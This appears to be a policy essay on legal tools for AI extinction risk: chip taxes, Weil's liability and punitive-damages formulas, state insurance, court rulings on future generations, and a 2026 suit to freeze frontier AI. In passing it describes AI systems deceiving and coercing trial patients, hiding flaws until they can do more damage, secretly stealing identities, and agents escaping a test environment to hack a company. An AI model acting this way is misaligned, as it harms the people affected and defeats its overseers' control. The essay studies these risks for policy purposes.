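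Counting chips is much easier than estimating the probability of extinction, and the revenue from a chip tax could reduce the risk directly if there were enough useful safety research to fund. But the tax would be poorly targeted. If the run in the example used 10²⁷ calculations, a charge of $11.2 billion would come to about $11 per 10¹⁸ calculations. A developer that used as much computing at a tenth of the risk should pay about $1.10 per 10¹⁸, but a chip tax would charge both developers the same. A government could give the safer developer a rebate, but it would then have to estimate the risk of each run.

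## Liability when no one is left to sue

Liability also makes a company count other people's losses, and it doesn't require the government to estimate the risk of each training run in advance. The company pays only if it harms someone, and by then a court can see how large the harm is. If the household with the wood stove had to compensate its neighbours after every fire, it would stop lighting fires, just as it would under the tax. Liability also works when the harm is uncertain. A company with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage expects to pay $1 million, so it gains from any precaution that removes the risk for less.

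After an extinction, there would be nobody left to sue, no court to hear the case and no company to pay damages. Liability can also fail after disasters that leave survivors. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it. Limited liability adds to the problem by capping what a company's shareholders can lose.

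An AI accident that killed a million Americans would cost $10 trillion at the usual value of a statistical life, while Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion. Damage of $3 trillion would already wipe out its shareholders, so they would gain nothing from precautions that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $3 trillion. The victims couldn't collect even $2.2 trillion, because the company's shares would collapse after such a disaster. Insurance would add little. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths.

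### Strict liability, insurance and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes several changes to US tort law, under which people sue over injuries and other private wrongs. He was still presenting the three main ones in February 2026, in the Berkman Klein Center talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

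Today, someone injured by an AI system would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts apply this test narrowly. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer could likewise follow every standard safety practice and owe nothing, even if no known practice makes its system safe. Weil would apply strict liability, under which developers pay for harm no matter how careful they were, as people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already do. Developers would then have a reason to invent better safeguards, or to delay a launch until someone else did.

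Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance against injury much more expensive.

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could plausibly do, and the developer could release the system only after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount, or investors willing to put up the money. This would help if a company's leaders didn't believe in the danger, because they would still have to convince a cautious insurer. But the requirement depends on liability, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that its client would never have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance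 alone probably won't make companies bear their costs.

Weil would use punitive damages, which courts add to a victim's compensation, to address harms too large for anyone to compensate. In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. The patients who fall ill can sue. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a system with larger goals might have hidden this flaw until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for taking that risk as well as for the patients' injuries.

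### How large the award would have to be

A developer pays only if a survivable accident happens, so the award must be larger than the expected loss from the catastrophe:

award = (probability of catastrophe × its loss) / probability of the survivable accident

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, at a loss of $10 quadrillion. That is slightly less than the $11.2 quadrillion calculated earlier for everyone now alive. Suppose it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident like the one in the clinical trial. The expected loss from extinction is $10 billion, so the award is

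$10 billion / (1/1,000) = $10 trillion

Before the launch, a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $10 trillion would cost the developer an expected $10 billion, the same as the expected loss it imposes on everyone else. But no developer could pay $10 trillion, which is more than four times Anthropic's value.

Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, shares the bill among the victims:

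S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

S is one victim's punitive award, and N is the expected loss from uninsurable catastrophes. C_P is that victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the larger danger, and E_A is the average for all such injuries. If precautions that halve the injury would also halve the larger danger, E_P is 1. If the same precautions would reduce the larger danger by only 10%, E_P is 0.2, and the award is a fifth as large.

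If C_T is the harm expected before launch, the awards after an accident add up to N divided by the accident's probability, as in the simpler formula. But Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system has actually done, which makes the awards add up only to N. His worked example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) has the same problem. The trial does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, and the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient receives an extra $20 million, for a total of $2 billion, which is enough only if the accident was certain to happen. If its probability was 10%, the total should have been $20 billion, because with a total of $2 billion the developer expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

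Weil does allow for the accident's probability when he discusses the limits of his plan. In Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he says that if a catastrophe would cost ten times the most that anyone could insure, survivable accidents must be at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe. For a one-in-a-million risk of a $10 quadrillion extinction, the requirement is much stricter:

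| Most that the developer and its insurers could pay | How much likelier than extinction the accident must be | Lowest sufficient chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, about the largest policies today | 1 million times | Certain |
| $1 trillion, the limit Weil assumes in his paper | 10,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| $2.2 trillion, Anthropic's value | 4,500 times | 1 in 220 |
| $10 trillion | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 |

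When the award exceeds what a developer can pay, the developer loses part of its incentive to reduce the risk of extinction. Halving that risk would reduce the award from $10 trillion to $5 trillion, but a developer worth $2.2 trillion would go bankrupt either way. It would have no financial reason to pay for that reduction unless the same work also made the accident less likely.

Insurance can't restore the incentive. A fair premium for a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $10 trillion would be $10 billion, which a leading developer might afford, but no insurer has $10 trillion to pay out. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one of the standard tests of an insurable risk. A law that required full cover would therefore ban the system. If the law required only $1 trillion of cover, the fair premium would be $1 billion, a tenth of the expected loss from extinction.

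Liability works much better for smaller risks. If the system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000 Americans instead of everyone, the loss would be $1 trillion and the award $1 billion, which large companies can pay. For a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is $100 trillion, so nobody could pay a large enough award even if an accident was certain. Weil says the same about a 5% risk. For such cases, he wants a regulator that could ask a court to forbid training or release.

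### Whose lives the award would cover

Under a literal reading of existing law, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. In almost every US state, a dead person's estate can sue for what the person suffered before death, and close relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who lost it. After an extinction, there would be no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would award nothing. He would still change the statutes to include the value of a life to the person living it, and thinks the figure of about $10 million that US regulators use would be fine.

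That change would cover people who die but not people who are never born. Weil says the law should make developers feel the loss of "all future civilization" as well as 8 billion deaths, but his formula includes no way to value that civilization. How to value it depends partly on the purpose of punitive damages. If they replace the claims that victims would have brought after a catastrophe, people who never exist add nothing, because they would have had no claims. If the purpose is deterrence, which Weil considers the best reason for punitive damages, the award should match the whole social loss. On the total view, that loss includes the people who are never born.

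The table applies the simple formula to the losses calculated earlier, for two systems with different risks:

| Whose losses count | One-in-a-million extinction risk, 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident | One-in-100-million extinction risk, 1 in 100 chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, taken literally | Nothing | Nothing |
| Everyone now alive | $11.2 trillion | $11.2 billion |
| Living and future people, discounted at 1% | $25.2 trillion | $25.2 billion |
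| Living and future people, no discounting | $140 quadrillion | $140 trillion |

The award for the living would already bankrupt any developer of the more dangerous system, so counting future people makes no practical difference there. A large developer of the safer system could pay either $11.2 billion or $25.2 billion, and the choice between them would affect how much it spent on safety. *Extinction Bounties* values every life on Earth at the American figure of $10 million, which would raise the award by more than counting future people at a 1% discount rate would.

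### Accidents that never come

A system capable of killing everyone might also be capable of hiding its flaws until it could succeed. Weil accepts, in *The limits of liability* (2024), that his plan can't control catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first. He expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves, either because they have narrow goals and no reason to avoid getting caught or because they try to take control and fail. He adds that the plan can work without an accident, as long as developers believe one is likely enough. This helps only if developers and their insurers know the law in advance and take the danger seriously.

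Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making extinction less likely. The formula partly protects against this. If a developer halves the chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 but leaves the extinction risk unchanged, the correct award doubles to $20 trillion, so the expected payment stays at $10 billion. Weil's E_P term would also reduce awards for accidents that have little to do with extinction risk.

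But this protection fails when the developer can't pay the full award. If the developer can pay at most $2.2 trillion, halving the chance of an accident cuts its expected payment from $2.2 billion to $1.1 billion, so hiding the warning signs saves it money. The protection also fails if the developer eliminates compensable accidents, as Weil acknowledges.

### Juries and the Constitution

Juries would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil proposes that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. The jury would judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at launch. Weil says regulators and philanthropists also rely on such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have the advantage of knowing how the system failed.

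Weil also argues that juries can make large errors without distorting the incentive if they don't consistently err in one direction. That is true only if developers can pay whatever juries award. Suppose the correct award is $2 trillion, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 trillion or $3 trillion. A developer with $2.2 trillion would pay either $1 trillion or $2.2 trillion. Its average payment would be $1.6 trillion, which is less than the correct award even though the juries are unbiased.

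The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", a fixed formula that would leave juries less discretion. "Foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving itself. A court would count how many danger signs on a checklist, such as self-improvement, applied to the accident, and each one would multiply the damages. If the multiplier were four, an accident that did $10 million of harm would cost $640 million with three signs and about $41 billion with six. Weil objects that the formula gives every sign the same weight, and that many of them aren't simple yes-or-no questions. The award also wouldn't depend on how likely a catastrophe was. Developers could predict damages more easily from a checklist, though, and Weil would welcome a better one that approximated his own formula.

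US law currently puts much lower limits on punitive damages. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against a developer that followed standard practice. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil's $20 million per patient is 200 times the $100,000 in compensation. At nine to one, all 100 patients together would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion expected loss.

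In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Supreme Court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of an award for extinction risk would be for danger to such people. Weil replies that some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, and he told the podcast AXRP that a statute might satisfy due process by warning companies in advance. He doesn't expect courts to allow such awards on their own.

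### The state as insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that punitive damages would send a clear enough signal, since a developer might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. He proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophic liability and charge them a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size. If the fee equaled the expected loss, the developer in the example would pay $10 billion before training instead of facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion bill. The largest developers could pay a fee of that size, and the plan works even if there is never an accident to serve as a warning.

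A government agency would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect 15% of the group to answer "one in a million" and 30% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. Under certain conditions, each person does best by answering honestly if most others do. To stop developers from lying to lower their own fees, the agency could ignore each developer's answers when it sets that developer's fee.

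Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that many developers support. Under the usual formula for such subsidies, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A single contribution of $100 million would get no subsidy, while four contributions of $25 million would bring the total to $400 million, with the government paying $300 million.

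Honest experts can still all be wrong. The insurance would also never pay out after an extinction because, as Trout points out, governments are judgment-proof too. The fee for that risk is therefore a tax, which is how Trout describes it.

Nuclear power provides the main precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper recommends something similar for AI catastrophes. The government also charged nuclear operators fees based on a plant's maximum power output. Trout observes that this gave operators no reason to run their plants more carefully.

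Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson because it caps what the industry pays and leaves the public with the largest losses. He argues that this arrangement makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters, and that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not an advanced AI system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Fees that matched each developer's risk would answer much of this criticism, but the nuclear fees did not match each plant's risk.

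### Laws and bills in late 2026

No legislature appears to have enacted punitive damages for catastrophes that didn't happen. Recent laws mostly make it easier to sue over ordinary injuries. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies from defending themselves by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but gives accident victims no new right to sue.

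Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he describes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), and worked on a similar bill in New York. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. Under the Rhode Island bill, the model's developer would be liable if a human who did the same would be, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the theft. The developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. Neither bill advanced in 2025, though that July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Cognitive Revolution reported.

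Other proposals would reduce liability. *Litigating Catastrophe* argues that tort law should respond to catastrophic risks by removing some liabilities as well as adding new ones. That could make sense where fear of lawsuits delays something protective, such as a vaccine. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who obtain safety certificates from government-authorised private bodies should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

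A California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach. Weil objected that it would also have stopped people from suing over harm from a certified product they had never used. Unlike customers, these bystanders can't avoid a product whose certifier has low standards. He would be more inclined to support the idea if the protection covered only claims by users, and if developers without a certificate faced strict liability.

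## Court rulings on future generations and their use against AI risk

Courts can also order a developer to stop before anyone is hurt. Such an order, called an injunction, doesn't depend on anyone surviving to collect damages. But whoever asks for one must have standing, the right to bring the case, which most courts grant only to people who can show an injury of their own. Environmental campaigners have spent more than thirty years asking courts to relax that rule for future generations.

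### Courts that let people sue for the unborn

In 1990 a group of Filipino children, acting through their parents, asked a court to cancel every timber licence in the country. They sued for themselves and for generations yet unborn, who would inherit a country with almost no virgin forest. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court of the Philippines revived it in Minors Oposa v. Factoran (1993). The court found "no difficulty" in letting the children sue for succeeding generations, because each generation is responsible for preserving the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology for the next.

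The ruling had little practical effect. The court cancelled no licences, and the plaintiffs dropped the case after it went back for trial. In Arigo v. Swift (2014), which concerned a US Navy ship that ran aground on a protected reef, Justice Marvic Leonen argued for abandoning or sharply limiting the precedent, because a failed suit on behalf of the unborn might bind people who never chose their representative. He would allow such suits only under several conditions. One was a catastrophe so imminent that it required immediate protection, which a claimant in an AI case might try to show. Another was that the people represented had no conflicting interests. This would be harder to show, since later generations might want both safety from AI and the medicines it could bring.

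Colombia's Supreme Court went further in 2018, holding that future generations have environmental rights that limit what people may do today and declaring the Amazon a subject of rights. Twenty-five children and young adults had sued over deforestation in the Amazon. The government had promised to reduce net deforestation there to zero by 2020. The court gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five months to write an "intergenerational pact" for the forest with the plaintiffs. A year later Dejusticia, which had supported the plaintiffs, reported that the government had not complied.

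Living children with a stake of their own brought both cases. Neither court had to decide whether anyone could sue for the unborn alone.

### Courts that protected the later lives of people already born

Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set a goal of climate neutrality by 2050, but it contained few details about the two decades in between. Young people from Germany, along with complainants from Nepal and Bangladesh, challenged the law in the case known as Neubauer.

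The Federal Constitutional Court of Germany (2021) rejected the complainants' argument that the law failed to protect their lives and health. It held that the state has a duty to protect people from climate change, but that legislators have wide freedom to choose how. The court finds a violation only if the state has taken no precautions, or if its measures are clearly unsuitable or fall far short of their goal.

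The complainants won on a different argument, based on freedom. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could emit about 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onward and still do its share to limit warming. The law allowed so much by 2030 that less than 1 billion tonnes would be left. Someone aged 20 at the time of the ruling could therefore face drastic restrictions on travel, heating and work from the age of 30. The court held that legislators had to spread the burden more fairly over time. It also held that a future harm can be a present violation, especially where a course of events "can no longer be corrected" once it has begun.

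The court upheld the rights of people who were already alive. The Ecologic Institute's *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* explains that the state must also protect future generations, but that they have no fundamental right of their own and no standing to enforce that duty. Koessler and Araújo (2021), in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*, still present the ruling as a model for protecting later generations, and Hartwig (2024) calls it a game changer.

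According to Natural Justice's *Neubauer et al. v. Germany* (2022), the court gave legislators until the end of 2022 to set targets for the years after 2030, and one day after the ruling became public, the government promised to act quickly. Parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought climate neutrality forward to 2045, but these gains have not been secure. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* describes a new case by Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, who argue that a 2024 amendment to the law is too weak.

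In Held v. Montana, sixteen young people challenged a state law that barred officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment and requires the state to maintain it "for present and future generations". The plaintiffs won at trial in 2023, and the Montana Supreme Court affirmed the decision in December 2024. The court rejected the state's argument that Montana's emissions were too small to matter globally. The ruling struck down the ban, so officials could again consider emissions, but it did not order any cut in them.

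### Courts that refused or narrowed standing

The plaintiffs in Juliana v. United States were 21 young people, an environmental group and the climate scientist James Hansen, who acted as guardian for future generations. They asked federal courts to order the government to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of the young people had suffered real injuries and that government policy had plausibly contributed to them. But it dismissed the case by two votes to one, reasoning that judges could not design and supervise a national energy policy. It did not decide whether Hansen could represent future generations. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences against an approaching asteroid. She argued that the Constitution does not allow the government to destroy the nation. The case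 ended in March 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

In KlimaSeniorinnen (2024), four women, most of them over 80, and an association of more than 2,000 older women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court refused to hear the four women's individual claims. It required individual applicants to show intense exposure to harm and a pressing need for protection, because otherwise almost anyone could sue over the climate. But it let the association sue, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life.

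The individual test would be strange to apply to extinction, because everyone's exposure is the same and as high as possible. An association might have a better chance than an individual. But the court also said that states owe their obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights to people currently alive, even though future generations are likely to bear a heavier burden.

In January 2026, the District Court of The Hague built on this ruling in a case that Greenpeace brought on behalf of the residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island under Dutch rule. The court found that the Netherlands had failed to protect them adequately from climate change, so this ruling also protected people already alive.

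### The advisory opinions of 2025

Two international courts issued advisory opinions addressing future generations in 2025. These opinions guide governments and judges but don't bind them as a judgment would. In July the International Court of Justice advised that states must take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing law, not as a separate right that future people could enforce. The court also said the care required depends on the probability and severity of the harm, which is similar to the expected-loss reasoning economists use.

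In an opinion published the same month, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised a right to a healthy climate that protects present and future generations collectively. It also found a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override, against human conduct that irreversibly damages the ecosystem on which life depends. This is the nearest any of these courts came to a rule against destroying the conditions for humanity's survival. The norm concerns the environment, though, so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to software.

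### Guardians and commissioners

A public guardian could in principle sue on behalf of future generations without showing a personal injury, but few countries have given anyone much power to do so. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001, but let the office lapse after one term. Hungary created a commissioner in 2008, then replaced the role in 2012 with a less independent post within the general ombudsman's office. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review public bodies and publish recommendations but cannot veto decisions. When parents used the Welsh law that created the office to fight a school closure in 2019, a judge described the law's duties as too general and aspirational to enforce in court.

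The UN Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted in September 2024, is a political commitment and doesn't create standing either. It defines future generations as all those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet".

### People expected to exist

The second half of that definition marks the main difference between the harms in these rulings and extinction. The Philippine court protected people who would need forests, and the German court protected people who would face restrictions after 2030. Both groups would be alive to suffer the harm. If humanity died out in 2050, nobody would be alive in 2100 to lack a forest or bear an unfair share of emission cuts. A judge who reads "future generations" as people who will exist could conclude that extinction violates no later generation's rights, because there would be no later generation.

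A court could avoid that conclusion by recognising a right to come into existence, but none of these courts did so. It could also recognise a duty that isn't owed to any particular person. Article 20a of the German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". The Federal Constitutional Court of Germany treats that as a duty judges can enforce, even though future people hold no corresponding right. A similar duty to keep humanity in existence would fit Frick's view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake.

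The simplest legal case against AI extinction risk leaves out the unborn, because extinction would kill everyone alive and every legal system already protects their lives. People who might never exist would matter mostly when a court weighed an order's benefits against its costs. Suppose a system carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and would provide $100 billion in benefits to the public. On the figures used for the training-run charge, the expected loss is $11.2 billion for people now alive and $25.2 billion if future people count at a 1% discount rate, so the benefits exceed the loss either way. Without discounting, the expected loss is $140 trillion, and a court should stop the project. No court appears to have decided a case by such a calculation.

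### What a claimant against AI risk would need

The requirements vary by country, but a claimant would have to deal with five of them almost anywhere.

**Standing.** In the United States, a small risk can sometimes be injury enough. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was around 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had almost half a million members, so the court expected two to four of them to fall ill. That reasoning doesn't carry over to extinction:

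| | Skin cancer | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected victims among 490,000 members | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | 91% | 1 in 200,000 |

The cancers occur more or less independently from person to person, so a large group is almost sure to include a victim. Extinction would kill everyone or no one, so adding members to the group raises the expected death toll without making it more likely that somebody will be harmed.

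Most of the climate rulings bind governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. A claimant could sue a government for failing in a duty to regulate those companies. In Germany, the claimant would have to show that existing rules were clearly unsuitable or far too weak. Even the flawed climate law in Neubauer was not found to be that inadequate. The freedom argument that succeeded in that case would help little, because it depended on a fixed carbon budget, and no constitution sets a budget for extinction risk.

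Companies can also owe a duty directly. In 2024 a Dutch appeals court held that the oil company Shell must help limit dangerous climate change. But the court overturned an order for Shell to cut emissions by 45%, because it could not determine what percentage applied to one company.

**Causation.** The same court doubted that making Shell sell less fuel would reduce emissions, since other companies could sell it instead. AI developers could make a similar argument about their rivals. Montana's judges rejected the argument that one polluter's contribution is too small to count. That argument is even weaker for a developer whose system could cause extinction by itself, but a claimant must still link the danger to that system rather than to AI in general.

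**Proof of a probability.** In 2010, two courts considered claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A US appeals court held that speculative fear was not an injury. Germany's Constitutional Court held that the complainant had to explain how the disaster could happen, however large it might be. In 2025, another German court rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE after finding only about a 1% chance that a glacial flood would reach his house within 30 years. The court accepted that large emitters could be liable in principle.

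The flood would have done only minor damage to the house, so a claim based on a 1% risk of extinction need not fail for the same reason. Claimants against AI also have better evidence than the collider's opponents, since many experts, and some of the defendants' own executives, say the danger is real. But they lack a reliable figure for the probability of extinction, so a judge would have to choose among estimates that differ by factors of thousands.

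The plaintiffs in *Juliana* lost because they asked judges to supervise too much. A court could more easily require an independent safety review before training, or an official assessment that counts the risk. *Held* led to a similarly limited remedy, as did the 2008 ruling that the value of lower emissions is "certainly not zero". Under such orders, someone other than the court makes the final decision and could still accept the risk after considering it.

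### The San Francisco suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on that date. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control.

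The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
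- releasing advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers could lose control of

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property.

Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI threats. That could be enough, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can have standing under this law if it spends resources responding to an unlawful practice. The groups' standing therefore rests on the resources they diverted rather than on a future extinction. Federal courts have become more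 sceptical of standing claims based on diverted resources, which may be one reason the groups chose a state court.

The opening paragraphs of Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refer to the possible deaths of "literally every human being on the planet" but do not mention future generations, which the legal argument doesn't need. The argument combines the danger of those deaths with harm that has already happened, including a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline. These threats are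 easier to present to a judge than extinction because they have identifiable victims.

Past hacking is a stronger argument for an order against hacking than for a freeze on all progress. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive, but notes that proving a serious risk is different from proving that a court may suspend a whole field of technology. A freeze would also be hard to apply. If a new model were better at medicine and worse at programming, a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable". Nor would a freeze bind developers outside the case, including those in China.

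According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response by 13 November. Five days later, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) mentioned no ruling. Bot Mutiny also describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Developers could therefore face legal trouble for cooperating on safety as well as for racing.

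State governments may be better placed to sue. The Florida Attorney General can enforce consumer law in the public interest and need not show diverted resources. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state also alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the company's duty of care. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states have asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it did not say the lawsuit was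 the reason.

### Should judges speak for the unborn?

The main objection to all these cases is democratic, because voters can remove legislators who sacrifice too much or too little for the future but usually can't remove judges. *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Klimaschutz* (Kotulla and Kotulla, 2022) reports doubts about whether the German court should have taken over broad decisions that belong to an elected legislature. In response to KlimaSeniorinnen, Switzerland's parliament voted to declare that the country was already doing enough.

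The unborn also cannot correct or dismiss anyone who claims to represent their wishes. A safety campaigner might tell a court that future people want to exist, and a developer might reply that they want the cures and wealth that advanced AI could bring.

Defenders of the rulings reply that elections are also flawed, because the people who will live longest with a decision often have no vote on it and politicians have reason to look no further than the next election. The German court gave this as a reason for a constitutional duty that legislators cannot simply ignore, and the European court thought that associations might be the only way for these people to be heard. Judges can also leave most of the choice to elected politicians, as when Germany's court told parliament to plan for the years after 2030 and parliament chose the targets.

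This reply is strongest where a constitution mentions future generations, as in Germany and Montana, because elected representatives agreed to that text. California's Unfair Competition Law is a general statute about business conduct, so it is a weaker basis for halting an industry to protect future generations. The reply also has less force where living people are in danger, since American voters can elect a Congress that will protect them from AI. But most of the people an American developer puts at risk live in other countries and, like future generations, cannot vote in that election.
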